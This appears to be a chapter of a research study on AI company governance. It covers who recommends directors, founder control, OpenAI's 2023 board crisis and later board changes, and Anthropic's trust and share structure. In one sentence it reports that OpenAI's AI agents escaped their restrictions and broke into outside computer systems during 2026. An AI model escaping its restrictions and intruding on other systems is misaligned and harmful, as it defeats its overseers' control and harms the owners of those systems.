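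Ferri and colleagues had more direct evidence. Since 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has required listed companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director. The researchers looked for these disclosures for 20,746 directors who joined boards between 2010 and 2019, and found that companies had named the source for only 5,590 (27%). Search firms had recommended 42% of those 5,590, existing independent directors 29%, and chief executives or other executives about 20%.

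Chief executives tended to recommend candidates who were closer to them. Among candidates with a direct connection to someone at the top of the company, 84% of those the chief executive recommended were personally connected to the chief executive, compared with 49% of those independent directors recommended. Chief executives made more of the recommendations at companies where they were powerful, for example because they also chaired the board. Shareholders later cast more votes against the directors whom chief executives had recommended, which the researchers take as a sign that those directors sided with management.

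The chief executive may still influence the choice of directors when a board uses a search firm. About 26% of the candidates search firms recommended had a direct connection to the board. In 70% of those cases, or roughly 18% of all recommended candidates, the connection was to the chief executive.

The true share of directors whom executives recommended is probably higher than 20%, because companies seem less willing to disclose such recommendations. The study can't show that a recommendation made anyone more loyal, since chief executives may recommend people who already agree with them. This distinction matters little for a study of AI boards, because both explanations lead to a board friendlier to the chief executive. Private companies are a bigger obstacle because they don't have to disclose recommendations at all. Researchers have to rely on interviews and court records for the years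 when OpenAI and Anthropic were private.

### Founders with the votes

At some companies, one or two shareholders can reject any candidate for director, so it hardly matters who recommends them. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Page and Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet. Their shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary voting shares carry one. Someone who held all the ten-vote shares would need only about 9.1% of the company (1/11) to have half the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares. Musk's control of SpaceX is even firmer, because his Class B shares alone let him choose most of the directors.

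The boards of these companies can formally appoint and dismiss chief executives, but if directors dismissed Zuckerberg or Musk, he could soon use his power as a shareholder to replace them and get the job back. Directors at those companies might still be useful as advisers, or as witnesses who could resign and explain why. Alphabet's directors, by contrast, could dismiss Pichai if Page and Brin agreed.

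Founder control is becoming more common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The share structure may not explain the difference, because founders of especially promising companies may be better placed to demand extra votes.

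The effect of founder control on safety depends mostly on the founder, who can delay a dangerous model without fear of angry shareholders or release it without worrying about the board. Anthropic's arrangement depends less on one person, because its founders share their special vote and a trust elects most of the directors.

For companies like these, a dataset should replace co-option with three columns for each seat: who can fill it, who can remove the director in it, and who proposed that director. These may be different people or groups. For example, a founder might have the power to remove a director whom an independent committee found through a search firm. That director has reason to be careful about opposing the founder, even without feeling any loyalty.

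### Can staff and suppliers overrule a board?

Altman had no special shares, yet he got his job back and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes this to "superstakeholders", here OpenAI's staff and Microsoft. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies gradually give up social aims because directors fear a takeover or believe they must maximise profit. OpenAI's nonprofit board had no shareholders to fear, but its staff could withhold their work and Microsoft its computing power, which ordinary shareholders can't do.

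Employees on a fixed salary usually want a stable company, since they could lose their jobs if a risky plan fails. Shares make risk more attractive by giving them a large part of the gain if the plan succeeds, and skilled AI developers can easily find other work if it doesn't. OpenAI's staff had a lot to lose from Altman's dismissal, because outside investors had begun to pull out of a planned purchase of employees' shares, and some considered valuing the shares at zero. When the sale went ahead in February 2024, it valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft's power came from OpenAI's reliance on its servers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from them.

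In terms of the bargaining model, staff and suppliers can lower the value of any successor to the chief executive, even without a vote on the board, by making every alternative look ruinous. The chapter suggests that the nonprofit structure made this worse, because directors with no ties to investors and little contact with staff may not have known how either group would react. Independence from investors may therefore have a drawback if it makes their reactions harder for directors to predict.

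One remedy would be to tie the number of shares that employees receive to the company's safety record. The chapter recommends that an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, judge that record, rather than a board that might itself drift from the company's social aims. But such awards usually pay out after about three years, and the worst dangers might take longer to appear. The company could also raise money through bonds that it doesn't have to repay if it keeps to its social aims, and pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. Few investors are likely to want such bonds on the scale that AI companies need.

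The best reply to the argument is that OpenAI's directors had enough power but used it badly. The chapter concedes that it "can only speculate" about what happened and that the board may have miscalculated. WilmerHale's finding that the directors failed to foresee the upheaval also supports this reply. If the directors had prepared Microsoft, given the staff a convincing explanation and found a successor whom people would follow, they might have prevailed. On this view, preparation matters, and so does who the directors are, a great deal, because some people would have handled the dismissal better.

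The revolt was also extreme. About 95% of the staff threatened to leave over the removal of a popular leader, and organising such a threat over a six-week delay to a model would be much harder. A board that can't dismiss its chief executive might therefore still be able to postpone a release. But directors who remember a revolt may avoid smaller conflicts too, and a chief executive who knows this can push harder. The events of November 2023 are good evidence that staff and suppliers can reverse a dismissal, but much weaker evidence that they can control ordinary safety decisions. If a board held back a profitable model against the wishes of its staff and main supplier, and its directors kept their seats, that would be strong evidence against the chapter's view.

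## OpenAI's board before and after November 2023

OpenAI's is the best-documented governance crisis at an AI company. Most of its board seats changed hands within four months, and Elon Musk's lawsuit later brought many of the participants' private messages into court. The table lists the nonprofit's directors on each of seven dates. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as OpenAI Group.

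| Director | Background | Early 2023 | 16 Nov 2023 | 30 Nov 2023 | Mar 2024 | Oct 2025 | Jul 2026 | Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | • | • | • | • | • | • | • |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | • | • | | • | • | • | • |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president | • | • | | | | | |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | • | • | | | | | |
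| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher | • | • | | | | | |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | • | • | | | | | |
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn, investor | • | | | | | | |
| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Neuralink | • | | | | | | |
| Will Hurd | Former congressman | • | | | | | | |
| Bret Taylor | Software executive | | | • | • | • | • | • |
| Larry Summers | Economist, former Treasury secretary | | | • | • | • | | |
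| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician, former head of the Gates Foundation | | | | • | • | • | • |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, formerly at Sony | | | | • | • | • | • |
| Fidji Simo | Chief executive of Instacart | | | | • | | | |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general | | | | | • | • | • |
| Zico Kolter | Professor of machine learning | | | | | • | • | • |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | | | | | • | • | • |
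| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | | | | | | • | • |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | | | | | | • | • |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher | | | | | | | • |
| Total | | 9 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| With a safety background | | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom row uses the narrow rule, which requires paid work mainly on AI risks. Sutskever does not count in early 2023 because his superalignment team did not exist yet.

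D'Angelo is the only person with a seat on all seven dates. Brockman returned to OpenAI as president after the crisis but did not get his board seat back. Nakasone and Kolter joined the board in the summer of 2024. Ogunlesi joined and Simo left to become an OpenAI executive, both before the restructuring in October 2025.

Summers resigned in November 2025, after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to GeekWire. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* quotes a list of eight directors from an OpenAI page dated 28 October 2025, as checked in March 2026. The list omits Summers, who was still a director in October. OpenAI probably edited the page after he left, which makes the October board easy to get wrong.

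In July 2026 the board added the heads of two banks, Vélez and Vince. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to a stock-market listing that could come in 2027. Both had worked at Goldman Sachs, Vince for 26 years, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026).

### The dismissal and the return

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

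Sutskever had prepared much of the case against Altman. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, he testified that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and sent it to the three directors who did not work at OpenAI. He also said he had waited to act until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had left the board earlier in 2023, which made that possible.

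The directors spent the weekend in talks about bringing Altman back. When the talks failed, they appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Altman decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft, according to his own account in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023). On Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to follow him. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed it, leaving three who still defended the decision. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

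### How the two sides agreed on names

By 19 November Altman was asking for changes to OpenAI's governance, including the removal of existing directors. According to Fortune (2023), the directors had agreed in principle to step down but refused to do so officially while they vetted possible successors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, led the talks between the directors, OpenAI's executives and its investors. Several people already expected Taylor to be on the new board.

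The directors' remaining bargaining power came mostly from their refusal to resign. Altman's supporters could take away the staff and computing power, but they needed the directors' signatures to take over the organisation itself.

The staff's letter demanded that the board appoint two new independent directors, and that all the existing directors then resign and Altman and Brockman return. It suggested Taylor and Hurd for the new seats. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. On the day of the letter, Nadella said that governance had to change and that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). He did not make clear whether Microsoft would ask for board seats. Reuters reported that some other investors were considering suing the directors.

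Messages between Altman and Microsoft's leaders, which became evidence in Musk's lawsuit, show part of the bargaining over board candidates. The Microsoft side responded to Diane Greene's name with a "strong, strong no", GeekWire reported. Greene had run Google's cloud business, a competitor of Microsoft's, which may explain the reaction. Nadella's testimony at the 2026 trial showed that he had disapproved of both Greene and Bing Gordon, a veteran video-game executive and investor, according to GeekWire. He also disliked an offer, not very seriously made by someone on the thread, to quit for six months and take a seat.

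By the evening Altman had proposed the three people who would form the new board, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called Summers smart but "so mercurial" and thought he was too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers, given their conversations and the state of the talks. He called the situation "bullshit" but said he wanted to save the company, and asked whether the others could accept it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

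Altman's wording suggests that he was passing on terms he could tolerate, although he formally proposed them. The messages also show that Microsoft, which had no vote, could object to a candidate before the outgoing directors could appoint them. They show much less about the other side of the negotiation, such as whether Toner and McCauley suggested anyone Altman rejected.

No side got the board it had asked for. The staff wanted every director gone and Hurd back, but D'Angelo stayed and Hurd did not return. Altman, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Microsoft got no director, though Nadella publicly called the changes a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". Fortune (2023) reported on 22 November that the new three-member board was supposed to assemble a larger one, and that both Altman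 and Microsoft wanted seats on it. Altman got a seat in March 2024, but Microsoft got only an observer, whom it later withdrew.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers supervised WilmerHale's investigation of the dismissal. The firm interviewed former directors, current executives and advisers to the old board, among others. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024, the day it announced Altman's return to the board.

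The summary rules out concerns about safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors or customers as reasons for the dismissal. It criticises the old directors mainly for acting hastily, without warning the company's most important partners, carrying out a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns.

These findings are plausible, and Sutskever's later testimony supports the one about haste. But the summary does not settle whether Altman had deceived the directors. "A breakdown of trust" could describe a dishonest chief executive or suspicious directors, and anyone judging the dismissal would need to know which. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. Without the full findings, outsiders can't tell how the lawyers weighed that evidence.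 The old directors had secured an investigation but had no say over who ran it or what OpenAI published.

### A takeover by the chief executive and investors?

Critics of the new board say that people with money took control of a charity in November 2023. In his complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted, Musk argues that OpenAI had deliberately chosen directors with experience in AI policy and no financial stake, so that safety and openness would come before profit. Once those directors used their independence, the company's staff, suppliers and investors made its survival depend on their removal. Musk's description of the old board is largely accurate, although he was trying to win a lawsuit.

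On this account, control belongs to whoever can decide who sits on the board in a serious conflict. Later events seem to fit. Altman rejoined the board within four months, and by July 2026 it included three financiers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups, counted six of the ten directors at that time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

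Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that they had joined the board believing an unusual structure might let a company govern itself in the public interest. Their experience led them to conclude that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments had to regulate AI companies. They said Altman's behaviour had weakened the board's oversight of important decisions and safety procedures, and saw his return to the board and the departure of safety researchers as bad signs. If they are right, replacing the directors would help little, even if the new ones were excellent.

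A takeover does not explain the first new board very well. If Altman and Microsoft could have dictated terms, they would hardly have left Altman without a seat or kept D'Angelo, who had just voted to dismiss him. Summers joined even though Smith thought him too risky, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, got no vote. Weissman's argument is also weaker now, because Kolter testified in 2026 that the Foundation's safety committee had formally asked for two model delays. Christiano would also be an odd choice for a board that exists to protect profits, since he joined while saying publicly that OpenAI was not on track to reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level.

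### A competent board in place of an inexperienced one?

Taylor's defenders can argue that a board that nearly destroys its company protects nobody. If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built the same models under a board with no duty to put the public first. Directors who care about safety therefore also need the skill to dismiss a chief executive without destroying the company.

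Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made an early version of this argument in an email to Nadella on 19 November 2023. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces the email among exhibits from the lawsuit. Scott blamed the crisis on fights over computing power and on Sutskever's resentment of a colleague's promotion. According to The Times of India's *What Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott told CEO Satya Nadella in email*, he thought inexperienced directors had heard one side of the story and failed to foresee the consequences. The business journalist MacLellan (2023) also thought the directors had badly mishandled the dismissal.

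Scott worked for a company that wanted Altman back, so his account is not neutral. Sutskever's account is harder to dismiss because he had voted against Altman. He testified that the process was rushed, and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. He had also relied heavily on what Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told him, without checking some of it with the other people involved.

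The new directors had more relevant experience. Taylor, for example, had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and had chaired Twitter's board when Musk bought the company. A few days after Toner and McCauley's article, Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine. They cited WilmerHale's findings and said that Altman had been highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. They also pointed to a new board committee on safety and security and agreed that governments had a role in regulating AI.

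The new directors' experience of Altman is useful but limited evidence. He had just been reinstated after a dismissal over his honesty, so he had a strong reason to be open with them. They also couldn't easily know about anything he hadn't told them.

Competence better explains why the old directors lost than who replaced them. Greene had run a large technology business, the kind of experience critics said the board needed, but Nadella opposed her. D'Angelo shared responsibility for the dismissal but kept his seat. If the aim was a board able to oversee an AI company, it is strange that none of its first seven members had a safety background. Kolter's arrival five months later suggests that the board came to see this as a gap.

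When Taylor testified in 2026, a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff doing AI safety research. He replied that OpenAI Group did the research and ensured safety, while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that he had left out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. This may have been careless wording, since he was answering a question about researchers, but it is an odd description from the chairman of a nonprofit whose main power is its control of an AI company.

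### A compromise that neither side wanted?

In a third account, the new board resulted from a stalemate. The outgoing directors had legal authority over OpenAI but were about to lose its staff, who backed Altman. Altman had no legal way to remove the directors. Each side could stop the other from having a functioning company, so they looked for people both could accept. Taylor was acceptable to the staff and had no part in the original dispute, Summers came from outside the AI industry, and keeping D'Angelo meant that a member of the old board could see what the new one did.

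This explanation fits the messages better than either alternative. It accounts for Altman's irritation, Smith's doubts and the small size of the first board, since three names are easier to agree on than seven. The old directors also obtained an investigation, which a defeated side usually could not demand.

But the balance did not last. By March 2024 Altman was back on the board, D'Angelo was the only director left from the other side, and none of the four people who joined that month had a safety background. If the two sides had shared power, the outgoing directors might have been able to insist on at least one successor who shared their concerns. The new board may have asked such people and been turned down, or Toner and McCauley may never have made such an appointment a condition. Either would make it more plausible that the two sides shared power, but there is no public evidence for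 either.

The evidence favours a compromise as the explanation for the board of three that took over in November 2023. The old directors' mistakes help to explain why they had so little bargaining power. From March 2024, Altman's side had the advantage because the people who might have opposed him no longer helped choose directors. This does not mean that investors controlled the board, and outside authorities could still change its course, as two states did in 2025.

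### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began a review on 9 October 2024 and worked with her counterpart in California, Rob Bonta. Taylor acknowledged that OpenAI had changed the plan in discussion with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth roughly $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025).

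Besides requiring an independent majority on OpenAI Group's board and keeping the chair of the Safety and Security Committee off it, the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) sets three conditions on who sits where:

- Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides the committee's chair must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- OpenAI Group must have committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations, made up entirely of independent directors.
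- Anyone who serves on both boards must take yearly training on the duties owed to each.

The nominations committee could make it harder for Altman to choose directors informally, though he has a vote on the Foundation's board, which makes the final appointments. The training seems less useful because OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer, an employee of the business, helps teach directors to put the nonprofit's mission first.

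The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to any change to OpenAI Group's charter that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. This makes it harder to remove the nonprofit's control quietly. But the agreement mostly regulates how many people serve both organisations at once. It does not require any director to know about AI safety, beyond what the committee's work demands in practice, and it does not keep the chief executive off either board.

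Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" over the original plan but maintained that the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. KPBS reported that OpenAI did not answer a request from the news organisation CalMatters for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

### Does Christiano's appointment meet the condition?

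The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, which gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. When it added Vélez and Vince in July, it put them on both boards. By then Kolter was the only one of the Foundation's ten directors who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, did early work there on training models with human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He became a member of the Safety and Security Committee and a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. The Foundation said his appointment built on its commitments to the two states, but did not say the appointment fulfilled this particular commitment.

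The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls for at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on OpenAI Group's board. Under that wording, Kolter and Christiano satisfy the requirement, because an observer is not a member of the board.

California's wording is less clear. It requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano counts if "current" means a director at the deadline. If it means a director at the time of the agreement in October 2025, he does not count, and someone such as Seligman or Nakasone would have had to give up a seat at OpenAI Group.

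The second interpretation seems more likely because it fits the purpose of reducing overlap between the boards and matches Delaware's version. Not For Private Gain had reason to hold OpenAI to the strictest terms, but it too asked only for a second director who served solely on the nonprofit's board. The stricter interpretation would have had one advantage, which is that the director would already have known how the company worked.

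Meeting the condition changes the balance of votes very little. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors (82%) still sit on both boards, compared with 90% in July, and they can outvote Kolter and Christiano on any question that goes to the full board. Meeting the condition also leaves OpenAI Group with no voting director who has a safety background under the narrow rule, because the only two directors who do, Kolter and Christiano, now serve only on the Foundation's board.

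In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk over the next year, and 15% over three years, that rapid progress in AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify. He added that other members of the committee and the leadership were taking the danger seriously.

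He joined after a summer in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restrictions and broke into outside computer systems, as Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) emphasised. The board may have wanted his advice, his reputation, or both. His appointment did not satisfy everyone in Congress. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight existed.

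### Christiano's government post

News reports disagree about whether Christiano still works for the US government. Axios wrote that he "served" as a senior technical adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department. CAISI is part of that department, so the newspaper may have counted one job as two.

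The best first-hand evidence suggests that he still held the post when he joined the board. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement says that he "is" a senior technical adviser at CAISI. A note adds that, in that role, he will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all evaluations of models, which would make little sense if he had already left. His personal statement does not mention the post. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* covers his original appointment to CAISI's predecessor and does not settle his present position. It does correct another detail in the Financial News report, which said he had led the agency. He was its head of AI safety, one of several members of its leadership team.

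If he still holds the post, he works for both the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and CAISI, the government body that tests OpenAI's models. The Foundation has promised to keep him away from CAISI's tests of OpenAI and its competitors. This addresses the most obvious conflict, but the government loses his help with evaluating models, which had been a large part of his work there.

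## Anthropic's board and its trust, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's board changed over the same three years as OpenAI's, but nobody is known to have tried to remove its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Comparing the two is useful because a trend that appears at both companies can't be due only to OpenAI's crisis. The comparison is loose, though, because most of Anthropic's founders stayed and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no equivalent at OpenAI, chose most of the new directors.

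### How the trust chooses people

The trust is legally a shareholder. When Anthropic raised its third large round of investment in 2023, it created a class of stock, Class T, that only the trust holds. Anthropic's announcement of the trust that year described five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust has the same purpose as the company and must use its powers to make sure that Anthropic balances profit with the public interest.

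Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who has lost interest, but also one who often disagrees with the others.

The trust's power over the board grew in stages, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. The company promised that the trust would elect a majority of directors within four years. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental design and thought young companies often work best with few people to consult. It also gave its newer investors the right to elect one director.

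By October 2026 the board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), concludes from the company's charter that holders of common stock elected two directors, investors with preferred shares elected one and the trust elected four. The trust must also receive advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the directors it elected time to object. But the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

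### The directors

The table counts directors with a safety background under the narrow rule used for OpenAI, which requires paid work mainly on AI risks.

| Date | Directors | Total | With a safety background | Of those, outside management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Luke Muehlhauser | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| June 2024 | Both Amodeis, Razavi, Jay Kreps | 4 | 2 | 0 |
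| June 2025 | Both Amodeis, Razavi, Kreps, Reed Hastings | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Late April 2026 | Both Amodeis, Razavi, Kreps, Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Late October 2026 | Both Amodeis, Razavi, Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president, the chair of its board and Dario Amodei's sister. Both count as having a safety background because he led a safety team at OpenAI and she was vice-president for safety and policy there. Razavi is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm that invested in Anthropic.

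Muehlhauser ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy and had earlier led a research institute on the dangers of advanced AI. He left in May 2024, when the trust appointed Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent. A year later it appointed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who had worked in the Trump White House, joined in February 2026. Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed on 14 April.

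Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's arrival gave the trust's appointees a majority. Four of the seven directors must therefore have held trust seats, but it is unclear who the fourth was. Anthropic had credited the trust with choosing Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan but did not mention the trust when it announced Liddell's appointment. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston first assumed that Liddell was the fourth, then decided Daniela Amodei was more likely. Loops later settled on Liddell by elimination, since the two Amodeis fit the two seats for common shareholders. The answer affects any measure of independence, because if Daniela Amodei held a trust seat, the trust's majority depended on one of the company's founders.

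The majority lasted just over five weeks. Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026, probably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left three directors from the trust's seats and three others, so the trust's directors could not outvote the rest as long as the trust left one seat empty. Under the charter in force before the stock-market listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly over delaying a model, he would have decided. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but he wouldn't have needed to, because a tied motion fails.

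### The trustees

| Trustee | Known for | Joined | Left | Safety background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | | No |
| Kanika Bahl | Global health | 2023 | By autumn 2026 | No |
| Zach Robinson | Running charities | 2023 | By autumn 2026 | No |
| Jason Matheny | Security and technology policy | 2023 | December 2023 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment research | 2023 | April 2024 | Yes |
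| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | | No |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | By autumn 2026 | Wide rule only |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics | July 2026 | | No |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | October 2026 | | No |

Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND, is the hardest to code. He founded the Georgetown centre where Helen Toner worked, so a coder who counts Toner should probably count him too. He left the trust to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left for the government's new AI safety institute, and two years later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

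Cuéllar became a trustee on 21 January 2026. In Anthropic's announcement, Shah said that the trust needed leaders who understood AI's role in competition between countries. Cuéllar had helped write a report on the most advanced AI for California's governor, which would count under a rule that included unpaid work. Within months he had moved into Anthropic's management. No publicly known rule forbids this move, but it weakens the trust's independence, because a trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it, even if the trustee owns no shares.

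Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, to its trust on 9 July, although Lichtenberg dates his arrival to June. Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). His appointment brought the trust to four members, with one place empty.

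The number of trustees with a safety background fell from two of five in September 2023 to one of four that December and none of three in April 2024, and it stayed at zero after that.

### What the comparison with OpenAI shows

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people with a safety background left and senior executives from other industries joined. OpenAI's board lost its safety experts in a fight over the chief executive, whereas Anthropic lost Muehlhauser, Matheny and Christiano one at a time to other work. So a board can lose this kind of expertise without anyone trying to remove it. Both companies were growing very quickly and may have wanted directors who had run large businesses.

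By November 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had two outside directors with a safety background, Christiano and Zico Kolter, while Anthropic had none on its board or its trust. OpenAI had come under far more pressure from state attorneys general and the public to show that someone independent was watching its models. Its crisis may eventually have led it to recruit safety experts whom a company with less turmoil saw no need to recruit. But the Foundation's other directors can easily outvote its two experts, and Anthropic's chief executive has himself worked on safety, so the counts alone don't show which board is more careful.

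The share of Anthropic's directors from outside management also rose, from two of four to four of six. The bargaining model predicts that a chief executive this successful would get a less independent board. The trust may explain the difference, since the model doesn't include a third party that fills empty seats.

### One share for the trust and one for the founders

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its leaders extra votes for the first time. The stock-market filing of 26 October confirmed it. Anthropic now has five classes of stock:

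- Class T: a single share, which the trust uses to elect and remove most of the directors. It has no expiry date.
- Class F: a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. It belongs to a company that seven of the founders own.
- Class E: shares for employees other than the founders, with votes on a few specified matters.
- Class A: the shares that the public can buy, with one vote each.
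- Class N: shares without votes, mostly for business partners such as Amazon and Google.

Only Classes A and N carry a right to profits. The 50.1% does not shrink when Anthropic issues more stock. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the controlling vote.

The seven founders have to act together. They are the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, another co-founder, is not in the group. If a majority of the group can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a serious quarrel among the founders would give ordinary shareholders real power. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the group for 90 days.

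After that, the board would have three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to resist takeovers, since a hostile buyer can't replace all the directors in one year. The filing also covers the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission acquires the trust's share. Even then, Anthropic's directors would have to follow the rules on its public benefit purpose.

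The Securities and Exchange Commission declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November, and the company set a price of $83 a share the same day (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering closed on 20 November, with sales of 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), at the listing the trust still had the right to choose four of the seven directors, and the founders controlled the election of the other three. There was no sign that anyone had filled the empty seat on the board or the one on the trust.

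### Who can overrule the trust?

| Action | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Elect or remove four of the seven directors | The trust, subject to a check on one of the four |
| Elect the other three directors | The founders |
| Reject the trust's choice for one "designated" seat, or its removal of that director without cause | Employees, if the board's nominating committee refers the matter to them |
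| Choose new trustees | The existing trustees |
| Change the trust without the trustees' consent | Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders |

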